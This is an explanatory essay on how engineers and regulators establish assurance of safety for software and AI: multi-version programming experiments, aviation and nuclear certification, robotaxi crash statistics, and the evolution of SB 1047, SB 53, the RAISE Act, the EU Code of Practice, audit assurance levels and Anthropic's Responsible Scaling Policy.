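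### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

A 1986 experiment showed that the assumption that separately written programs fail independently can be badly wrong. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

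Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times in the million test cases. They did so 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

The programmers made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Even the programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

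Knight and Leveson cautioned against generalizing from their experiment, since the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved one problem. The experiment showed that the versions' failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied, but separate versions may still make a system safer. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think that engineers drew too negative a lesson from it. They point out that Airbus flight controls, which use diverse software, had accumulated enormous flying time with apparently no critical failure where Airbus used that diversity. They concede that such a record takes years of service to build and is hard to turn into a numerical estimate of reliability. The approach is attracting new interest because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's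 *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes. Whoever uses these versions must still find out how often they fail together.

### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini came to the testing problem from a different direction. They asked how confident a reasonable person should be after watching a program run without a failure. Their answer uses Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For someone who starts with almost no idea of the rate, the chance that a program with t clean hours behind it will survive another s hours is

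t / (t + s).

When s equals t, the chance is one half. A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For an even chance of a billion clean hours in the future, one must already have seen a billion. (The same starting belief gives a 95% upper limit of 3/t on the failure rate, so the two methods agree.)

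Engineers know something about a program before they test it, including who wrote it and how. Littlewood and Strigini consider how much this knowledge could add. If a development method has succeeded all n times it has been used, then on similar assumptions its chance of succeeding again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal specification, but the specification may describe the real world wrongly. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one kind alone, though they judge the improvement to be modest. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, must have almost all of that confidence before testing begins.

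Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if engineers built a system that met the aviation target, nobody would know that when it entered service. Their argument does not show that the software is dangerous. They note that some complex products turn out to be extremely reliable once many copies have been in use for years.

### Certifying the work instead of the failure rate

Aviation regulators had already reached the same conclusion about measurement. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, publishes DO-178, the main standard for airborne software. The 1985 edition says its drafters considered numerical limits on software errors but left them out because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". The current edition, DO-178C of 2011, says much the same about predicting reliability from measures of the development process, in a passage that *Software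 Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes.

DO-178 prescribes how carefully the developer must work. In the 1992 edition, which the study group describes, the developer assigns each piece of software a level from A to D according to how bad its failure would be. Level A covers software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. The standard has more than 60 objectives, and higher levels require more testing, more review and more independence between the people who write the code and those who check it. About 60% of the standard concerns the process, such as planning and change control. The rest concerns the product, including how much of the code the tests must exercise. Developers must be able to trace every requirement through the design to the code and the tests. If the FAA finds a fault, it treats it as a sign of a weakness in the process and expects the developer to correct both.

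The billion-hour figure stayed in force for aircraft systems, but the FAA guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote applied it "excluding software faults". A flight control system could therefore pass certification against that figure even though nobody had estimated the failure rate of its software.

One can defend this as an honest match between promise and evidence. The drafters state their reason openly, and the number is still useful for physical parts, whose failure rates engineers can estimate from components. Developers must do more work when the danger is greater, and because the drafters set no number for software, developers had no reason to invent one. The Boeing engineers whom the study group met went further and argued that the requirement for software should be zero failures, supported by a logical argument rather than statistics. That would replace one promise that tests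 cannot confirm with a stricter one, though developers can at least act on it by removing every fault they find.

Littlewood and Strigini were not persuaded. As they read it, the authorities require a very low failure probability, know that nobody can prove it, and therefore accept "some other, insufficient method of certification". If the one-in-a-billion figure came from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including bad design, so leaving software out means nobody has shown that the total risk is acceptable. The study group adds that only practitioners' experience supports the belief that the DO-178 objectives are the right ones. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a middle position, arguing that measurement is impractical for much software but possible for some, so a developer who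 only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

The software exemption is too public to count fully as quiet reinterpretation. The authorities replaced a limit on failure rates with a standard of conduct, closer to reasonable care than to a guarantee, and published their reason. But passengers don't read DO-178, and those who hear that critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours would naturally assume that this includes the software.

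The safety record since then is good, and the best-known failures involved poor algorithms or wrong requirements, which careful coding does not fix. In 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth in Australia because of a poor algorithm for filtering false spikes in sensor data. Littlewood and Rushby note that this software had no diverse backup. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified. Checking a program against its requirements will not catch errors in the requirements. The study group had warned in 1998 that mistakes made when setting requirements generally have the most serious consequences.

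### Sizewell B: a number that tests could reach

British nuclear regulators handled the same problem differently. Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast that started up in 1995, has a computerised primary protection system that shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. Littlewood and Rushby say the system's software, about 100,000 lines of code, was too complex for anyone to claim plausibly that it contained no mistakes. A protection system acts only when the reactor needs it, so its target is a probability of failure per demand.

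In 1991, the regulator's draft guidance set one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that anyone could assume for safety-critical software. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support that claim at 95% confidence. The requirement for Sizewell B's primary system was looser, at one failure in 1,000 demands, which would take about 3,000 tests to support at the same confidence. This tenfold reduction matters a great deal because each test has to imitate a plausible emergency, with sensor readings that change over time as they would in a real one.

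The looser figure was acceptable because the program did not have to protect the plant alone. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the protection system fails once in 1,000 demands. An unprotected break then occurs about once in a million years. If a fault occurs every year, the same system would leave it unprotected about once in 1,000 years, which is far too often. Sizewell B therefore also has a secondary protection system made of hard-wired circuits, with no software. It does much less than the primary system, but either can shut the reactor down.

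Engineers still can't multiply the two systems' failure probabilities, since an emergency that defeats one system may also be hard for the other. But a very simple system might contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby found that engineers can multiply the complex system's failure probability by the probability that the simple one has any fault. If the complex system fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 5% chance that the simple one has a fault, the pair fails on at most one demand in 20,000. This bound is cautious because it assumes that a faulty simple system fails whenever the complex one does. The 5% is an illustration, and an assessor would have to justify such a figure from proofs, reviews and tests of the simple system.

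The regulator based its consent on several kinds of evidence, not on statistics alone. *Sizewell B*, a 1991 ministerial answer in Hansard, said that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. Nuclear Electric set up an internal assessment team, extensively used a tool that analyses code without running it, and ran tests chosen to be statistically representative of real demands. The inspectorate wrote in an appendix to the study group's report that statistical testing of this kind was not yet well enough proven to settle the reliability figure. Testing could therefore support the claim of one in 1,000 but did not have to establish it alone.

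From this experience, the study group concluded that only modest levels of reliability can be demonstrated for software, and recommended that "safety cases should not require levels of software reliability beyond these". EDF Energy (2024), which now runs Sizewell B, still describes a safety case with two legs, one for excellence of production and one for independent checks, which include statistical testing. In an early application to gun turret software, statistical testing found every fault that standard techniques had found and some that they had missed, according to REF 2021, a British assessment of university research. ONR (2024), the regulator, reports that testing of the protection system plays a significant role in the safety justification for Hinkley Point C, the next British reactor of this general type.

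Of the cases so far, Sizewell B is the closest to one where the makers matched their safety promise to the available evidence in advance. They did not have to accept a more dangerous plant, because a simple backup covered what they could not show the computer would do. Aircraft designers have less room to do the same, because a reactor can reach a safe state within seconds, while an aircraft's control system has to keep working until the aircraft has stopped on the ground.

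### Driverless cars: a record that grew

The benchmark for driverless cars is human drivers, who kill people often enough for the rate to be measured. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They took the rates for human drivers from US national statistics.

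| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a single case, to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The third column gives the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. The figures in the last column are much larger because the cars will have some crashes, and it takes many events to distinguish a rate of 0.87 from one of 1.09. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles on their own, usually with a person ready to take over. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before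 the cars went on sale.

Driverless cars went into service anyway, a few cities at a time, and driving there produced the data. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 96 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2025 and 127 million by the end of September. In China, Baidu reported about 140 million driverless kilometres (87 million miles) by late 2025, but it has published much less than Waymo about its crashes.

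Waymo now has strong evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Through June 2025, they had about 80% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 90% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. In a published analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's own researchers estimated that serious crashes were 85% lower, with an uncertainty range of about 40% to 99%. Waymo supplied these figures, but federal rules require it to report crashes, so outsiders can check the counts. A joint study with the insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

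For deaths, 127 million miles is too short a distance to show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Even with no deaths, it would leave an upper limit of 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. By then, Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, both of which began when another vehicle came from behind. If both count, a fleet with no further deaths would need about 580 million miles to show a rate below the human one. At its pace in the summer of 2025, Waymo would reach that distance in 2029, but it will probably do so sooner because the fleet was growing. This is far less than 11 billion miles because the cars seem to be much more than 20% safer. A fleet whose true death rate is 80% below the human one would have about an 87% chance of passing a 580-million-mile test. The human benchmark is rough because the national rate includes fast rural roads,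 while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

The averages are also a poor guide to unusual situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal and endangers children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about twenty cases in a few months. No one was injured, so the injury statistics did not include them. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had reported fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco struck a woman whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

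Waymo's total also combines miles driven with many versions of its software, and each update changes somewhat how the cars drive. If the updates mostly help, the older miles understate how safe the cars are now. But if an update introduced a rare and deadly fault, the average would barely change for a long time. The same is true if the cars moved to icy roads or motorways, where they have driven less.

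## Reasonable assurance in AI law: California's SB 1047 and its successors

In early 2024, California's legislators took up SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. They had no record to work from comparable to Waymo's millions of miles of driving. The bill covered models trained with about ten times as much computing power as any then in existence, and nobody had yet seen the harms it described. For part of that year, it required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, a phrase that auditors had spent decades learning to apply.

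### What lets an auditor give assurance

An auditor who approves a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement, which is an error large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. The US standard reproduced in *AU-C Section 200.06* (2019) calls this a "high, but not absolute, level of assurance". The PCAOB's *AS 1001*, an older standard from the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, attributes this limit to the nature of audit evidence and of fraud. Auditors see only part of the evidence, and people who commit fraud try to conceal what they did.

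The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 ED*, a draft of the international standard for checking things other than financial accounts, recognises two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. An auditor giving reasonable assurance concludes that a report is correct, while one giving limited assurance does less work and concludes only that nothing has come to light to suggest that the report is wrong. The difference is much like that between ruling out a dangerous ability in an AI model and testing for the ability without finding it.

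Reasonable assurance is possible in accounting partly because everyone agrees on the criteria. Published rules define revenue and debt, so two competent auditors should reach much the same answer. According to IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements*, the final version of the international standard puts more emphasis on whether the criteria are suitable.

Auditors get much of the remaining assurance from sampling. Suppose a ledger totals $100 million and an overstatement of $5 million would matter. The auditor picks entries at random, giving every dollar the same chance of selection, so larger entries are more likely to be picked. If about 60 sampled entries all prove accurate, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the overstatement is below 5% of the total. This works because the tolerated error is fairly large and the sample comes from the ledger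 itself. In tests for rare AI failures, the tolerated failure rate is usually much lower, and the test cases are usually not sampled from actual use.

Auditors also have professional duties, which the Federal Register (2024) lists as including due care, scepticism, independence and competence, and in the US the PCAOB inspects their work. Even so, its inspectors found in 2023 that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. (They pick riskier audits on purpose, so the overall rate is probably lower.)

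All this concerns accounts for a year that has already ended. When an auditor checks a company's forecast, the international standard ISAE 3400 allows only moderate assurance about the assumptions, and the auditor ordinarily gives no opinion on whether the forecast will come true. A promise about what an AI model will never do, made before the model is trained, is much closer to a forecast than to past accounts.

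Cost can also determine the level of assurance. A 2022 EU directive required large companies to get limited assurance on their sustainability reports and provided for a later move to reasonable assurance. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping that second step to spare companies the extra cost, and the EU has since done so.

### SB 1047 from February to June 2024

As introduced by Senator Scott Wiener on February 7, 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required developers to decide before training a large model whether they could make a "positive safety determination". They could make one only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for changes that people might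 make to the model later. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. One way to qualify was to show that the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked such capabilities. Other developers had to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down, and follow a written safety protocol. A developer that failed to meet the high bar therefore broke no law but had to take on extra safeguards, which is essentially precautionary activation written into a statute.

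This version already used the phrase "reasonable assurance," though less prominently. The safety protocol had to provide reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent the harm.

An April version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept the same test. By early June, the test had changed, and a developer qualified if it could provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, includes the bill's one-line definition, under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

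That definition addresses the complaint that the bill demanded proof, but it sets no minimum level of confidence. A developer who is 60% confident and one who is 95% confident both fall short of practical certainty, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. Auditors at least have the word "high" to guide them, along with a century of practice in judging how much evidence is enough. SB 1047 adopted the auditors' term but left a new state agency to work out how much evidence it would require.

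The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, objected that developers had to decide whether they qualified for the exemption before training a model, when they could not yet test it. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models. It was right about the timing problem but wrong that this would stop training, because the exemption was optional. A developer without one could train its model under the bill's safeguards, test it, and claim the exemption afterwards.

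The committee accepted the first half and removed the exemption. It also saw little sense in entirely exempting some models from a bill whose premise was that all models of that size carry risk. Every covered developer then needed a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm".

This change made the bill tolerate more risk, since a model could now have a dangerous ability if its safeguards kept the risk reasonable. But it also turned reasonable assurance from a condition for an exemption into a legal requirement, so a developer that could not give it would be breaking the law.

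The committee also doubted whether developers could answer for what other people did to their models. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had retrained the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments). Leaked figures, which the committee treated with caution, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. On those figures, behaviour starts to change after retraining with about one 65-millionth as much data as the original training used. No test before release could cover everything that outsiders might do below the bill's retraining threshold. The committee's remedy was to let the new agency revise the threshold from 2027.

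### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a July 23 letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic said it shared the bill's aims but would not support the text as it stood. It objected mainly to enforcement before harm. The state could sue a company for large penalties because its testing did not give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry, but AI safety was "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and that applying the policy to one product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

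Anthropic proposed deterrence instead of enforcement before harm. Each company would decide what to put in its safety protocol and publish it. The state would act before harm occurred only if a company published nothing, failed to carry out its protocol, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company had used "reasonable care".

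The argument about an immature field is sound. No one could have written the AI equivalent of accounting rules in 2024, and a state agency with no experience of building models might well have required the wrong tests. But deterrence has a weakness that the letter doesn't address. It depends on a company being able to pay for the harm it causes, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. LawAI published a case for going further and making developers pay for the harm their models cause even if they had been careful. Such strict liability would avoid arguments over what counts as careful, but it would still be limited by what a company can pay.

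Wiener's amendments followed in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that the drafters replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout, knowing that "models can behave in unexpected ways" and that nobody could foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. The amendments also removed the perjury penalty and dropped the planned agency. Developers still had to record their tests before release, but no longer had to specify them before training. Civil penalties would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

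| Version | Operative words | What they applied to | If the developer fell short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February and April | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | A hazardous capability | It lost an exemption |
| Early June | "Reasonable assurance" | A hazardous capability | It lost an exemption |
| Late June | "Reasonable assurance" | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | It broke the law, and the state could seek penalties before any harm |
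| August | "Reasonable care" | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | It broke the law, but penalties needed harm or an imminent threat |

Calvin's explanation is the clearest example so far of drafters lowering an evidentiary bar because they accepted that developers could not meet it. But it is a sponsor's account of a compromise, and there were other pressures. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that opponents had misdescribed the standard. They told the public that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause catastrophe, and researchers at Caltech called such confidence "virtually impossible". By then the bill explicitly disclaimed certainty. According to Brookings, the misreading probably contributed to the phrase's removal. If so, the drafters dropped "reasonable assurance" partly because it sounded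 stricter than it was.

The change in penalties probably mattered more than the change in wording. Brookings calls it the most significant amendment and says it greatly reduced the bill's protective power. Under the June text, a developer with weak evidence of safety could be penalized before its model had caused harm, whereas the August text usually allowed penalties only after something had gone wrong.

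### Did reasonable care add anything to existing law?

Negligence law already makes people pay for injuries they cause by carelessness. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* had cited that rule in California's civil code that spring, before the bill used the phrase. Once the phrase was in the bill, critics could object that the bill told developers to do what the law already required.

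Supporters mostly agreed with the premise and presented it as an advantage. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that developers were already liable for failing to take reasonable care, and that the bill "provides more clarity than existing tort law". Marcus's *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* quotes the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, who thought the bill's value was in telling developers about a duty they might not know they had.

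The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), went further than that. In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person has to sue and then reconstruct what the company did. SB 1047 would have produced the evidence in advance, through a published protocol, records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and a yearly outside audit from 2026. The attorney general could seek a court order before any harm. The bill also listed what a court should consider in judging care:

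- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

Because the standard compared developers with one another, it could rise as the industry improved, or stay low if every company was careless in the same way. Courts have partly addressed the second problem. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios, although most tugs carried none, because a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. SB 1047 left room for the same conclusion by calling its four factors relevant "but not conclusive".

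A reasonable care standard still requires measurement. Under the formula from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $10 million safeguard reduces the chance of a $5 billion catastrophe. If it lowers that chance by one percentage point, it prevents $50 million in expected harm, and omitting it is negligent. If it lowers the chance by a tenth of a point, it prevents only $5 million, and the formula doesn't require it. Few AI tests are precise enough to show which of these reductions a safeguard achieves.

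In practice, courts often avoid such calculations by looking at conduct. If nobody in a small uplift trial manages a dangerous task with a model's help, the developer could hardly claim high confidence on that evidence. But it might still have used reasonable care if the trial was as large as any competent company would have run and the developer did not rely on it alone. A court can judge whether the developer took reasonable care even when the model's true risk is unknown, which is the standard's main practical attraction.

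The August amendments kept one requirement that concerned the outcome and did not mention care. A developer could not release a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A developer could in theory have done everything a prudent company would do and still have breached this requirement if its tests had missed the danger.

Anthropic cautiously judged the new version to be better. In its second letter, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, the company concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that auditors would have to measure compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care. That worry is reasonable, because an accountant can check a ledger against written rules, but deciding whether a company was careful enough is normally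 a jury's job after the event.

### The veto

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, though opposition had hardly softened. Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that OpenAI and Meta were among the major opponents, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI safety instead of the states. Mozilla and two other open-source groups complained that the definitions were still vague. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) records broader fears about competitiveness, small developers and inconsistent state rules. Supporters replied that the bill mostly codified what the large companies had already promised to do.

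Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

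The veto message contains no objection to reasonable care or to the level of proof. Lowering the standard in August had more or less won over Anthropic, but it did not prevent the veto. A veto message is a public justification and may leave out the reasons that counted most, such as pressure from the industry or from members of Congress who opposed the bill. But if the governor had vetoed SB 1047 because of the standard's wording, he would probably have mentioned it.

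### From proving safety to publishing a plan

Wiener introduced a successor, SB 53, in 2025. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not require anyone to find that a model is safe. Shortly before the bill became law, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described it as requiring a few very powerful companies to publish documents that most of them already shared, if inconsistently.

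The state can still win a case against a developer, but only by showing that the company failed to publish, broke its own framework or made a false or misleading statement, which is much narrower than proving danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that late amendments narrowed this further by excusing false statements made reasonably and in good faith and limiting some reportable incidents to those that caused harm. It also records that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company in the top tier, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

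Making a company's own promises legally binding gives its lawyers a strong reason to soften them, because the legal risk falls on whoever makes the clearest commitment. The state can enforce "we will not release a model unless we have ruled out this ability", but a developer that writes "we will consider the results of our evaluations" has promised almost nothing and can hardly be in breach. The law does require the framework to cover certain topics, and journalists and rival companies will notice a weak one, but these pressures don't remove the incentive to be vague.

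New York made a similar retreat in less time. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments removed the ban and replaced most of the text with language modelled on SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the amended Act requires published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

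"Unreasonable risk" is a relative standard that courts routinely apply in cases about defective products. California and New York both considered it for AI, but neither has kept it. The difficulty of measurement may be part of the reason, because a court would have needed to estimate the risk of a model that had not yet hurt anyone. Politics is at least as good an explanation, since Governor Hochul wanted New York's rules to match California's, and President Trump had ordered the Justice Department earlier that December to challenge state AI laws.

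Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required them. An auditor can readily check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework. It is harder to audit whether those tests were the right ones, because the criteria usually come from that framework, which the company wrote itself. The international assurance standard requires criteria to be neutral and complete, among other things, and a vague framework could fail both requirements.

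The EU has kept a judgment about risk at the centre. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer works through these steps:

1. It defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and justifies in writing which level it will accept.
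2. It adds a safety margin for errors in its own tests, including the chance that testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities.
3. It compares the model with the tiers and decides whether the risk is "acceptable".
4. It goes ahead with development or release only if the answer is yes.

The Code sets no number for "acceptable", just as the Clean Air Act set none for "ample margin of safety". The company proposes the criteria and is the first to apply them, but it has to explain its decision to the European Commission's AI Office, including the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Since August 2026 the Commission can also evaluate models itself and fine their developers. The developer therefore bears the burden of argument, which the American laws leave with the state. Transformer notes that most frontier companies had signed the Code, except Meta, and that signatories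 do not have to publish their frameworks and model reports in full. The public therefore sees less than it does in California, although the regulator sees more.

| Rule | What someone must prove or justify | What the developer only discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | The state proves a lack of reasonable care, or an unreasonable risk at release | Redacted protocol and audit report |
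| SB 53 | The state proves a failure to publish, a broken framework or a misleading statement | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, serious incidents |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | The state proves an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Safety protocol and incidents |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Framework and incidents |
| SB 315 | Much the same, with an outside audit each year from 2028 | Framework and incidents |
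| EU Code of Practice | The developer justifies to the regulator that the risk is acceptable | Summaries for the public; fuller reports go to the regulator |

### Grading the assurance

Audits of AI companies could also follow accountancy in stating how much assurance they give. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and many co-authors, proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The levels describe how far a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusions about a company's safety and security, not how dangerous its models are.

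At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. They see some non-public information but take much of the company's account on trust. This is roughly the best that outside evaluators had managed when the proposal appeared. At the second level, auditors examine the company as well as its models. They need wider access to internal documents, staff and systems to check important statements for themselves, including those about how the company makes decisions and which models it uses internally.

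The third and fourth levels require progressively less trust in the company. Auditors have deeper and more continuous access, and at the fourth level the evidence should hold up even if the company is actively trying to deceive them. Governments might want this level of assurance before relying on a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a general baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think the upper two are feasible yet. Some of the necessary methods, such as ways to verify what a data centre is computing without exposing trade secrets, still need research.

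The extra access makes a clean audit result more informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a failed safety test. If an audit that would uncover the failure 30% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 7%. If the audit would uncover it 90% of the time, the same result lowers the chance to about 1%. The published conclusion might be worded identically in both cases, so outsiders learn rather little from an audit report that doesn't state its level of assurance.

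Even the highest level of assurance would establish only that the company's evidence is genuine and omits nothing important. A perfect audit would not make tests that found no failures any better at ruling out rare ones.

Computer security has used graded assurance for decades, and the grades have often misled buyers. Laboratories award products one of seven levels under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. The requirements range from basic functional testing at the first level to a formally verified design at the seventh. A higher level means evaluators examined more evidence on whether the product meets its stated security requirements, but those requirements may assume a fairly harmless environment. Windows 2000 earned the fourth level in 2002, and Microsoft kept issuing security fixes for it until 2010.

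## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when no law required one, and found parts of it hard to apply. It was speaking partly from that experience when it told California's legislators in 2024 that AI safety was too new a field for fixed standards. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions of the policy.

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached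 the next level.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Prescribed test procedures, a sixfold safety buffer, and a pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | An affirmative case that a model is far from a threshold replaces the prescribed tests and buffer |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds, but no duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
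| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer threats from insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | The company no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | A trust that helps to oversee Anthropic can demand outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon |
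| 3.4 | July 2026 | The AI research threshold changes again |

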